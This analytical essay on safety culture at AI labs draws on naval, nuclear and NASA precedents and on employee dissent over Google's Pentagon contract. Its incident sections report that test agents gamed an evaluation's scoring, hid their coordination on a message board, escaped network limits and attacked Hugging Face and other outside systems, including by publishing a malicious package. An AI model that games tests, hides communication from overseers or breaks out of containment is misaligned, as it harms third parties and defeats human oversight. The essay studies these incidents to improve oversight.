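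These figures are impressive, but the Navy didn't record wrong settings that someone corrected in time. Nobody knew whether the crew caught ten of these errors a year or a thousand, so even this very reliable unit lost information about near misses.

The submarine force has a similar reputation. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE to certify submarines as safe. The program's staff revisit the loss of Thresher at annual training. The Navy had not lost a certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem since, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

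The Navy's reactor program is a good example of independent technical review. One office is responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal, and its director normally serves for eight years, far longer than most admirals stay in one post. The people who set the technical standards therefore don't answer to captains under pressure to sail.

It's harder to say how much of this reliability a lab gets by hiring veterans. Rochlin and colleagues chose organizations that seemed to succeed, so their work can't show how common such reliability is in the armed forces. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations may not be typical of a carrier's other work. The same project also covered a power company and civilian air traffic control, so an organization doesn't need to be military to be reliable.

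The habits also seem to depend more on the ship as an organization than on its individual sailors. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months, yet the ship stays reliable because experienced petty officers keep training newcomers. The crew of a new carrier had to learn a great deal before it could begin serious flight operations, even though the Navy had been running carriers for decades. A few veterans at an AI lab would have seen a good system work, but they would have to rebuild it with colleagues who hadn't.

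Military experience could also bring some bad habits. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organization that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready. They also accept that it will take more risks in wartime. A lab that thinks it is in a race with China could apply that wartime reasoning all the time.

### Secrecy, loyalty and hidden errors

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety*, he used formerly classified archives to show that the US military had a series of frightening close calls with them, despite a safety record that seemed almost perfect.

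One of Sagan's cases is the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland. The plane had been watching over an American radar base that gave warning of Soviet missiles, as a backup against false alarms. If a bomb had exploded in the crash, it could have destroyed the base and looked like the start of a Soviet attack, causing the kind of false alarm the patrol was meant to prevent.

Sagan's work supports normal accident theory, which holds that serious failures are bound to happen in sufficiently complex organizations and technology. He also thinks a strong military culture can make errors harder to find, because loyal members protect their unit's reputation and secrecy stops outsiders from checking. According to Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used later events, such as a 1973 nuclear alert, to judge whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes.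 In *On the Brink* (2013), Sagan wrote that American nuclear policy still too often seemed to assume that accidents would not happen.

The military's public record made its safety culture look much better than it was. An optimist could still say that the safeguards worked, since none of these close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

Feedback may explain part of the difference between carriers and nuclear weapons. On a busy day, a carrier's crew sets the landing engines between six hundred and a thousand times and learns within seconds whether each setting was right. Nuclear forces almost never find out how their plans would work in a real crisis. AI labs are in between, because they learn quickly whether a model can write working code but may need months to discover that it deceives its users.

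A safety rule copied from a flight deck can also go unpracticed. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this "did not reflect reality." The engineers examining the debris strike had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Government auditors had found in 1990 that NASA's local safety offices got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check, and NASA still hadn't fixed this by 2003.

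### Warnings at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested these practices. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the models as agents, which work through many steps on their own, and meant to keep them off the internet. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it.

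OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a hidden message board, and some agents reached the internet against the rules | Testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the network, and responders found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
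| July 5 | Agents had taken over the server that supplies software packages | Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity on internal systems | The next day, staff traced the Hugging Face attack to their own agents and began containing them |

On a Navy flight deck, sailors stop the work first and officers discuss it later. OpenAI's on-call staff did the opposite on June 27. The company has since moved closer to the Navy's rule: teams that receive a severe alert should now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This will probably help only if nobody is penalized for pausing an expensive run by mistake.

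Security monitoring did fairly well, raising the alarm on June 27, but people interpreted the alert poorly. A responder looking for intruders may be relieved to trace strange traffic to the company's own test. This is a guess about what the on-call staff were thinking, but OpenAI does say that such behavior may not fit existing categories of safety or security incident. It also says its current software for reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Such monitoring would combine a method from safety research with a security team's ability to respond at any hour.

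Information about the near misses also didn't reach the leaders in charge of incident response. One team had seen the message board in May, but in early July those leaders didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. Agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

Experience may even have made OpenAI overconfident. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing was "totally normal" and that people had done it for years, but he thinks the models had become capable enough to make it dangerous. NASA made a similar mistake when it treated earlier safe flights as evidence that the next one would be safe.

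Outsiders have reviewed the agents' behavior much more thoroughly than OpenAI's culture. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits, spent six days at the company and took no payment from it. But they did not review OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. So most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

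After the incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the same month, it dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave the work to other groups, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This could weaken independent review if those groups also run the tests they are supposed to judge.

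### Need-to-know rules

Need-to-know rules limit people and programs to seeing only what their work requires. Applying these rules to software might have made the attack on Hugging Face harder. OpenAI's agents first set up their message board with a login that many of them shared, although ordinary security advice is to keep agents separate. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued that such decades-old fundamentals still determine the outcome.

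Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls won't be enough as agents become more capable. OpenAI's experience partly supports them. After its staff closed the first security hole in the package server, agents found another within days.

Need-to-know rules can block warnings when applied to people. Suppose an engineer with a security clearance sees a model invent evidence while analyzing classified reports. The researchers who could best explain the failure may not have clearances, in which case the engineer can't show them what happened. If ten of a lab's 200 safety staff are cleared, a warning that might have reached all 200 will reach only those ten. By contrast, cross-checking on an aircraft carrier works because many people can listen in, including some with other jobs.

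A lab could write up such failures without the classified details, much as the NNSA left them out of the list of nuclear warning signs it gave Anthropic. But that list came after a year of testing, which is far too long to wait for an urgent warning.

AI labs already keep some information secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, let METR publish only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. Classified work would add restrictions that a lab couldn't choose to lift, even in an emergency.

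### Anthropic's security campaign

Anthropic's record is the closest thing to a test of whether a major security effort also makes a lab safer in other ways. In early April 2026, the company's security team began leading company-wide work to improve its defenses. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

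The campaign missed the tests Anthropic ran on its models, especially tests built by outside companies. In July, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during such tests. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told they were offline. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

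Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to these incidents. That is fair but incomplete. The models had no security barrier to break through, but the company also admits that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defense in these tests. Its security team seems to have concentrated on protecting Anthropic, while the danger was to other people. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, dated from January, so the campaign can't have prevented every incident.

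By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, faster than its staff could check them, and some reviewers dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. The freeze came months before the public incidents and must have slowed the company down, so it is better evidence of a healthy safety culture than a written policy would be, although the account is Anthropic's own.

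Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins was partly wrong. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away signs that their targets were real. It published the correction along with the fourth incident, which its first search had missed. These disclosures count in Anthropic's favor, since Sagan's archives document errors that the military kept secret for decades.

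### Why the incidents don't rank the labs

Models from Google and Meta also entered outside systems during tests. These incidents therefore don't distinguish labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms, such as Google and OpenAI, from Anthropic, which refused them.

The number of incidents a lab reports is a poor measure of its safety culture because it depends on how hard the lab looks, and a lab that never searched would report none. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts.

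Detection speed doesn't clearly favor either side. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), while Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. But OpenAI's attack was easier to notice because it was much bigger and Hugging Face had already announced it.

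The FBI veteran and the former NSA director OpenAI recruited both joined well before the attack. They didn't prevent it, but their jobs may have had little to do with model testing, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have done without them.

### Data that would answer the question

The time between the first warning and an effective response would be more informative than the number of incidents. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first sightings in late May and July 20, when staff began to contain the agents.

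Counts of near misses and unnecessary stops would also be useful, if people read them correctly. Suppose two labs each have one serious breach in a year. Staff at the first reported 40 near misses and stopped twelve tests, nine of them unnecessarily, while staff at the second reported two near misses and stopped nothing. The first lab looks worse on these counts, but its staff are behaving much more like an aircraft carrier's crew.

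To isolate the effect of defense work, researchers would need these figures for the same teams before and after a lab signs a contract. They could also compare teams that hired many people from the military or intelligence agencies with similar teams that didn't. In an anonymous survey, they could ask staff whether they would stop a test on their own authority, and what happened to the last person who did. They should report the results for safety researchers, security staff and people with clearances separately, because a high average could hide a group that is afraid to speak up.

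METR may soon be able to collect some of this evidence. It has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation is about the models' behavior, but METR could use the same access to ask how staff handled warnings. According to The Decoder, METR wants any thorough investigation of this kind to include staff interviews.

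Regulators may have a harder time because Europe's reporting rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. One such model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

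## Is a lab safer when objectors stay or when they leave?

Objectors who stay can make a lab safer through their own work, but they have little influence over its contracts unless management believes that people it badly needs might leave. In 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked the company to refuse the Pentagon's terms. As far as the public record shows, nobody whose departure would have seriously hurt Google threatened to resign before the company signed.

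### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and argue for change, which he called voice.

Managers take a complaint more seriously when they think the person making it might leave. But the people who care most about an organization's standards are often the first to leave, and the organization then loses its most persistent critics. This is the main reason to think resignations make a lab less cautious, because the researchers who remain have fewer allies the next time they want to delay a risky release.

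Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. He discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War inside the government but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could therefore discount them. Something similar could happen at a lab where the same people sign a letter against every military contract but don't resign.

Safety researchers who think a lab might lose control of its models have an unusual reason to stay, because they would face the consequences wherever they worked. Someone who changes banks, by contrast, escapes the old bank's bad service. This reasoning can also keep people at a lab too long, because the more dangerous its plans look, the easier it is to believe that leaving would make those plans worse.

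### Hassabis's case for trust

Demis Hassabis tried formal controls before giving up on them. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he wanted safety guarantees that would be "trustless," meaning they would work even if Google's leaders proved unreliable. But the ethics board met only once, and Sundar Pichai refused to let DeepMind become semi-independent under its own board. Hassabis told his biographer, in remarks Turner quotes, that he then put his energy "into creating real trust." He wanted a seat "at the table" so he could help decide safety issues as they came up.

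Hassabis also doubts that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch." OpenAI's history partly supports his doubt. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out. The staff's threat is also the clearest case of a threatened exit changing a frontier lab's decision, and it weakened the people who were supposed to oversee the company.

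Alex Turner, the safety researcher who left DeepMind over the Pentagon contract, accepts that a board might fail in a crisis. But he argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that an executive with a say in the company's decisions faces the same crisis with worse incentives. Executives own shares in the company, have friends among its leaders, and base part of their self-image on its success. They also argue in private, so nobody else can tell how hard they tried.

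Turner then asks what Hassabis has achieved from his position. The Pentagon contract contains no binding limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Turner thinks this may be the clearest red line that Google's Gemini project will ever face. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

This criticism holds only if Hassabis wanted binding limits and failed to get them, which isn't certain. He co-wrote the post that ended Google's weapons pledge, and has argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. If he found the contract acceptable, it would be little evidence of how much influence people gain by staying. The problem would instead be that a person can spend years gaining influence in order to defend a limit, and no longer believe in the limit when it matters.

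While still a research scientist at DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch criticized Hassabis's approach in an essay called "Trust is not Governance." He reviewed the lab's record since 2014 and called the Pentagon contract "the litmus test" of Hassabis's bet on trust. Kirsch wanted oversight that would be harder for the company to set aside.

Trust also depends on who holds the top jobs, and Google's AI leadership changed within four months of the contract. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet in August, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence was "close at hand" and that stepping back from daily operations would let him focus on its broader development, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). He remains senior, but employees who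 relied on him to run the lab responsibly now have to rely on someone else, whereas a binding rule would have stayed in place when he changed jobs.

Hassabis does want outside rules for the whole industry. In July, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his proposal for an American body that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. His position would be consistent if he thinks trust works among colleagues but not among competitors, as he may. Turner also wants legislation eventually, so the two men disagree mainly about what should restrain a lab until a law exists. A watchdog that screens models might have no authority over who can buy them.

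### What safety researchers can do from inside

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, has made an argument that favors staying, although he wasn't discussing the Pentagon. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that working out what safety measures a lab needs is easier than putting them into practice amid a frontier company's competing demands. If he's right, outsiders can invent a good safety method, but a lab needs people inside to adapt it to its own models and persuade busy colleagues to use it.

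Ten safety researchers who build a good monitor could improve oversight of every AI agent at a company with thousands of employees, even if they lose every argument about which customers it should serve. Their departure might therefore do more harm than that of a hundred engineers who signed the same petition.

The Pentagon contract makes work on Gemini's safeguards less valuable on classified networks, where Google must adjust its filters on request and can't see what its models do. A researcher who stays to improve the safeguards may protect ordinary users well without knowing whether the military has kept them on.

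Shah also thinks the AI safety community should stop seeking commitments from companies. Google dropped its weapons pledge in under seven years, which supports his view. Turner, who also has little faith in voluntary promises, concludes from the same history that companies need commitments they can't quietly drop, enforced by independent auditors and review bodies.

### Turner's campaign

Turner set out to stop Google's sales to immigration agencies and then its Pentagon deal, while keeping his job. He ruled out sit-ins and strikes because he expected Google to be ready for them. He also thought the company wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He believed a few stars drive each AI team, so ten people who were hard to replace might be enough. He then decided that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, might be enough on his own.

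The dates and results in the table come from *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

| Date in 2026 | What Turner tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Messaged Dean about Google's sales to immigration agencies | Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, who never replied |
| February 26 | Posted in support of Anthropic, then privately contacted colleagues who had reacted with a heart | About 250 people signed a petition to Dean |
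| Early March | Asked Dean to sign the legal brief supporting Anthropic | Dean signed |
| March | Sent memos urging Google to file a brief of its own | Google didn't, although Microsoft did |
| March 17 | Had lunch with Dean and proposed that he lead a body to review government contracts | Dean did not take up the idea |
| April 1 | Messaged Hassabis about his draft contract terms | Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment |

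Turner had the most success when asking little of the other person. The exception was the brief, which Dean signed, publicly breaking with his company's silence. But Dean could sign it on his own authority, while only Pichai could turn down the Pentagon, and Turner had no direct way to pressure Pichai.

Managers' confidence also slowed the campaign. Through March, senior managers kept telling Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept "all lawful use" terms. He wrote a memo arguing that Google would give in because of its government contracts and antitrust troubles, but he failed to convince them. Trust in Hassabis and his colleagues may therefore have lost the opponents several weeks in which more senior people could have objected.

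The campaign didn't really test Turner's theory that a few hard-to-replace people matter most. He wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed the contract. Turner is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never did, because he would otherwise expect the contract to contain at least some binding terms. But this assumes that a threat from Dean would have worked. If Dean did threaten to leave and Google signed anyway, the theory is wrong, and outsiders would see the same contract. Turner has chosen not to reveal what Dean said at lunch.

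The theory has some indirect support, including Pichai's remark after the Maven protest that he had listened to the people building AI. When Dean left in August 2026 to start a company, Pichai tried to keep him, according to Turner's essay. Google evidently valued him highly, but this doesn't show that it would have given up a Pentagon contract to keep him.

Turner also sought help from people outside Google, who wouldn't be risking a job there. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak up for Anthropic. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage and promised that his association would poll its members on a statement. By Turner's account, neither the poll nor the statement ever appeared. The association's director told him that it would have to wait until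 after Anthropic's deadline to act.

This account is one-sided, and Russell may have had good reasons. Still, it's some evidence against the idea that objectors speak more freely outside a lab. A professor doesn't have to fear Google's management but may still fear the US government, and has much less to bargain with than Google's chief scientist.

### The 25-page framework

Turner wrote his draft terms because he expected Google to answer a vague objection with an equally vague concession. If Dean had only asked Pichai not to sign a bad deal, Google might have signed one that merely looked better. Turner spent vacation days writing 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, and later published a general version as *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*. He says that experts in military and surveillance law praised it, including one who called it "actually pretty good."

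Besides setting red lines, the framework would have created a seven-seat Review Body to advise on government contracts. Google's chief scientist would have appointed its staff. To make the plan tolerable to the people selling the contracts, Turner gave Google Cloud two of the seats and limited any delay to ten days. Members would have recused themselves from decisions about their own deals.

The Review Body would advise the chief scientist and the chief executive in private but could not block a contract. If they overruled it, a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would disclose it. Google could abolish the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unfixed violations the body had found. Turner wanted to prevent Google from dropping the rules as quietly as it had dropped the weapons pledge.

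This design depends on objectors staying. A report that management ignored its own reviewers matters only if some employees who read it are willing to protest or leave. If everyone with strong objections had already resigned, Google could overrule the Review Body every year with few consequences. Turner's case for leaving is therefore somewhat at odds with his framework, though he wrote the framework while he still hoped to stay.

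The plan also relied heavily on one person, the chief scientist, whom Turner calls its single point of trust, needed only until the body had members. But Dean left Google about four months after Turner messaged Hassabis about the framework, and Hassabis, who distrusts such bodies, might have become the chief scientist who appointed its members.

The Pentagon would not have wanted even a perfect framework. A memo quoted by Lawfare directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." According to Lawfare, these constraints include technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The memo also put the risks of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment."

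Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier. Google would then have risked being blacklisted, as Anthropic was. But it probably had some room to bargain without walking away, since OpenAI says its own Pentagon contract left it full discretion over its safety mechanisms.

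### Signs that staff opinion mattered

The Pentagon took Google's staff more seriously than Google's management seemed to. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after protests. A former official said Google employees' signatures on the brief supporting Anthropic had added to these concerns. Some officials worried that Google could agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

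The Maven protest was therefore still affecting Google's military business eight years later. Turner takes some credit for the more recent doubts, because he had recruited Dean and nearly half of the DeepMind signers. His claim seems fair, although the Times relied on anonymous officials and Google still got the contract about six weeks after the report.

The Pentagon's doubts could also have made the contract worse. A customer who fears that a supplier's staff will force the supplier to back out has good reason to insist on terms that give the supplier no veto, and Google's contract gives it none. There's no direct evidence that the Pentagon wanted those terms because of the protests, and Google may just have bargained less hard than OpenAI. But objectors who stay and protest can't assume that their pressure will always move a contract toward the terms they want.

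Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest is better evidence that people inside can stop a project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google pulled out on February 11 after an internal ethics review, even though its proposal was among the successful submissions.

Besides citing a lack of resources, Google said it wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective," according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. These explanations don't rule out an ethical motive, because a company that hopes to win other Pentagon contracts wouldn't want to tell the Pentagon it found the project immoral. But the records described by Bloomberg establish only that the review came first, and a shortage of engineers could also have mattered.

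The petition to Dean can't have caused the withdrawal, because Turner organized it about two weeks after the withdrawal. If the ethics review was decisive, people with a formal role in approving projects achieved more in a few weeks than 250 signers did in two months. That would support Hassabis's preference for working from inside, and Turner accepts that Google's review is sometimes effective. It would also support Turner's preference for formal review, because somebody had to examine the project before Google could go ahead. Nobody has said publicly who conducted the review or whether any safety researchers took part.

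Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal to the same contest while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over its red lines. Anthropic was therefore willing to work on drone swarms even though it refused "all lawful use" terms, and the company that accepted those terms dropped out of the contest. This could reasonably have confused a researcher choosing between the two labs based on military policy.

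### Why staff have less leverage than in 2018

The Maven protesters had to persuade Google to give up a contract worth at most $15 million and some hopes of bigger ones. In 2026 the opponents had to persuade the company to risk the same treatment from the government that Anthropic had received. Even if Google's employees had been as determined and as hard to replace as in 2018, they would have been less likely to win.

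Competitors' willingness to sign weakened objectors' position whether they stayed or left. Once OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, Google's staff could keep their own company out of classified work but could not stop other labs' AI from being used in it, so management could question what a refusal would achieve. Researchers who wanted to leave for a lab with stricter terms had few options apart from Anthropic.

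A threat to resign worries an employer less when it is already cutting jobs, and carrying it out is riskier for the employee, who may struggle to find a job as good. Automation could have a similar effect if AI systems take over enough of an engineer's work. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to get management to be more open about its contracts, a more modest aim than canceling one, which the Maven protesters had demanded.

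Retention bonuses are a particular problem for people who threaten to leave as a group. Turner imagined Google offering senior members of such a group $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the others would doubt the plan could work, and nobody would know how committed the rest had ever been.

If a joint threat to resign works only when everyone holds firm, it becomes less reliable as the group grows. If ten people make such a threat and each independently has a 90% chance of holding firm, the chance that they all do is about 35%. If bonuses cut each person's chance to 70%, the group's chance falls to about 3%, while a single person's would fall only from 90% to 70%. This is why Turner built his plan around Dean, with a few senior colleagues in support. The example is too pessimistic about real groups, because losing six important researchers out of ten would still hurt a lab badly.

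Some AI researchers may have more leverage than ever. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* describes AI workers as "a rare bulwark" against authoritarianism while executives give in to the government, though its title implies that their power will soon decline. The labs compete fiercely for top researchers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that DeepMind's restructuring in August followed delayed models and a string of prominent exits. Losing more researchers would hurt a lab in that position.

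Since 2018, leverage has probably shifted from large groups of ordinary engineers to a few leading researchers. Ordinary engineers are easier to replace, while leading researchers can choose among several rich employers. Safety researchers are somewhere in between because they are scarce, but a lab under pressure to release its next model may miss the people who train it sooner than the people who test whether it's safe.

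### What happens to a threat nobody carries out

Turner's strongest argument for leaving is that staying affects the next decision. Dean, Hassabis and other senior staff stayed when Google signed the contract, despite their 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner thinks this teaches everyone who deals with them that "these safety people will not act, even at their own brightest line." He thinks a signer of the pledge has three honest options: explain why staying is consistent with it, say they no longer believe in it, or quit.

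His argument works even if managers care only about money. Suppose a contract would earn a lab $100 million, and losing a group of key researchers would cost it $500 million. If managers see a 30% chance that the group will leave, the expected loss is $150 million and they should turn the contract down. If they sign anyway and nobody leaves, they might put the chance at 10% next time. The expected loss would then be only $50 million, and the same threat would no longer deter them.

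A resignation can make the objectors who stay more credible, since management has seen that at least one objector was serious. But the person who resigns can't use that credibility. If one of 50 objectors leaves, the other 49 may become more persuasive. If 45 leave, the remaining five may be very credible, but the lab has little left to lose by ignoring them.

A few resignations by respected people may therefore do more for safety than a mass departure or none, provided that others with the same red lines stay and management knows it. A believable warning before a contract is signed might change the contract, whereas resigning afterward can influence only later decisions. Turner left six weeks after the signing, when his departure could still punish Google slightly and warn it about next time, but it was too late to bargain.

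People who have left can also put pressure on a lab by publishing what they know. Sofia Liguori, for example, published what she knew about DeepMind's lifetime ban on disparaging the lab. Google later softened the ban, but it has not announced a similar concession on the Pentagon contract.
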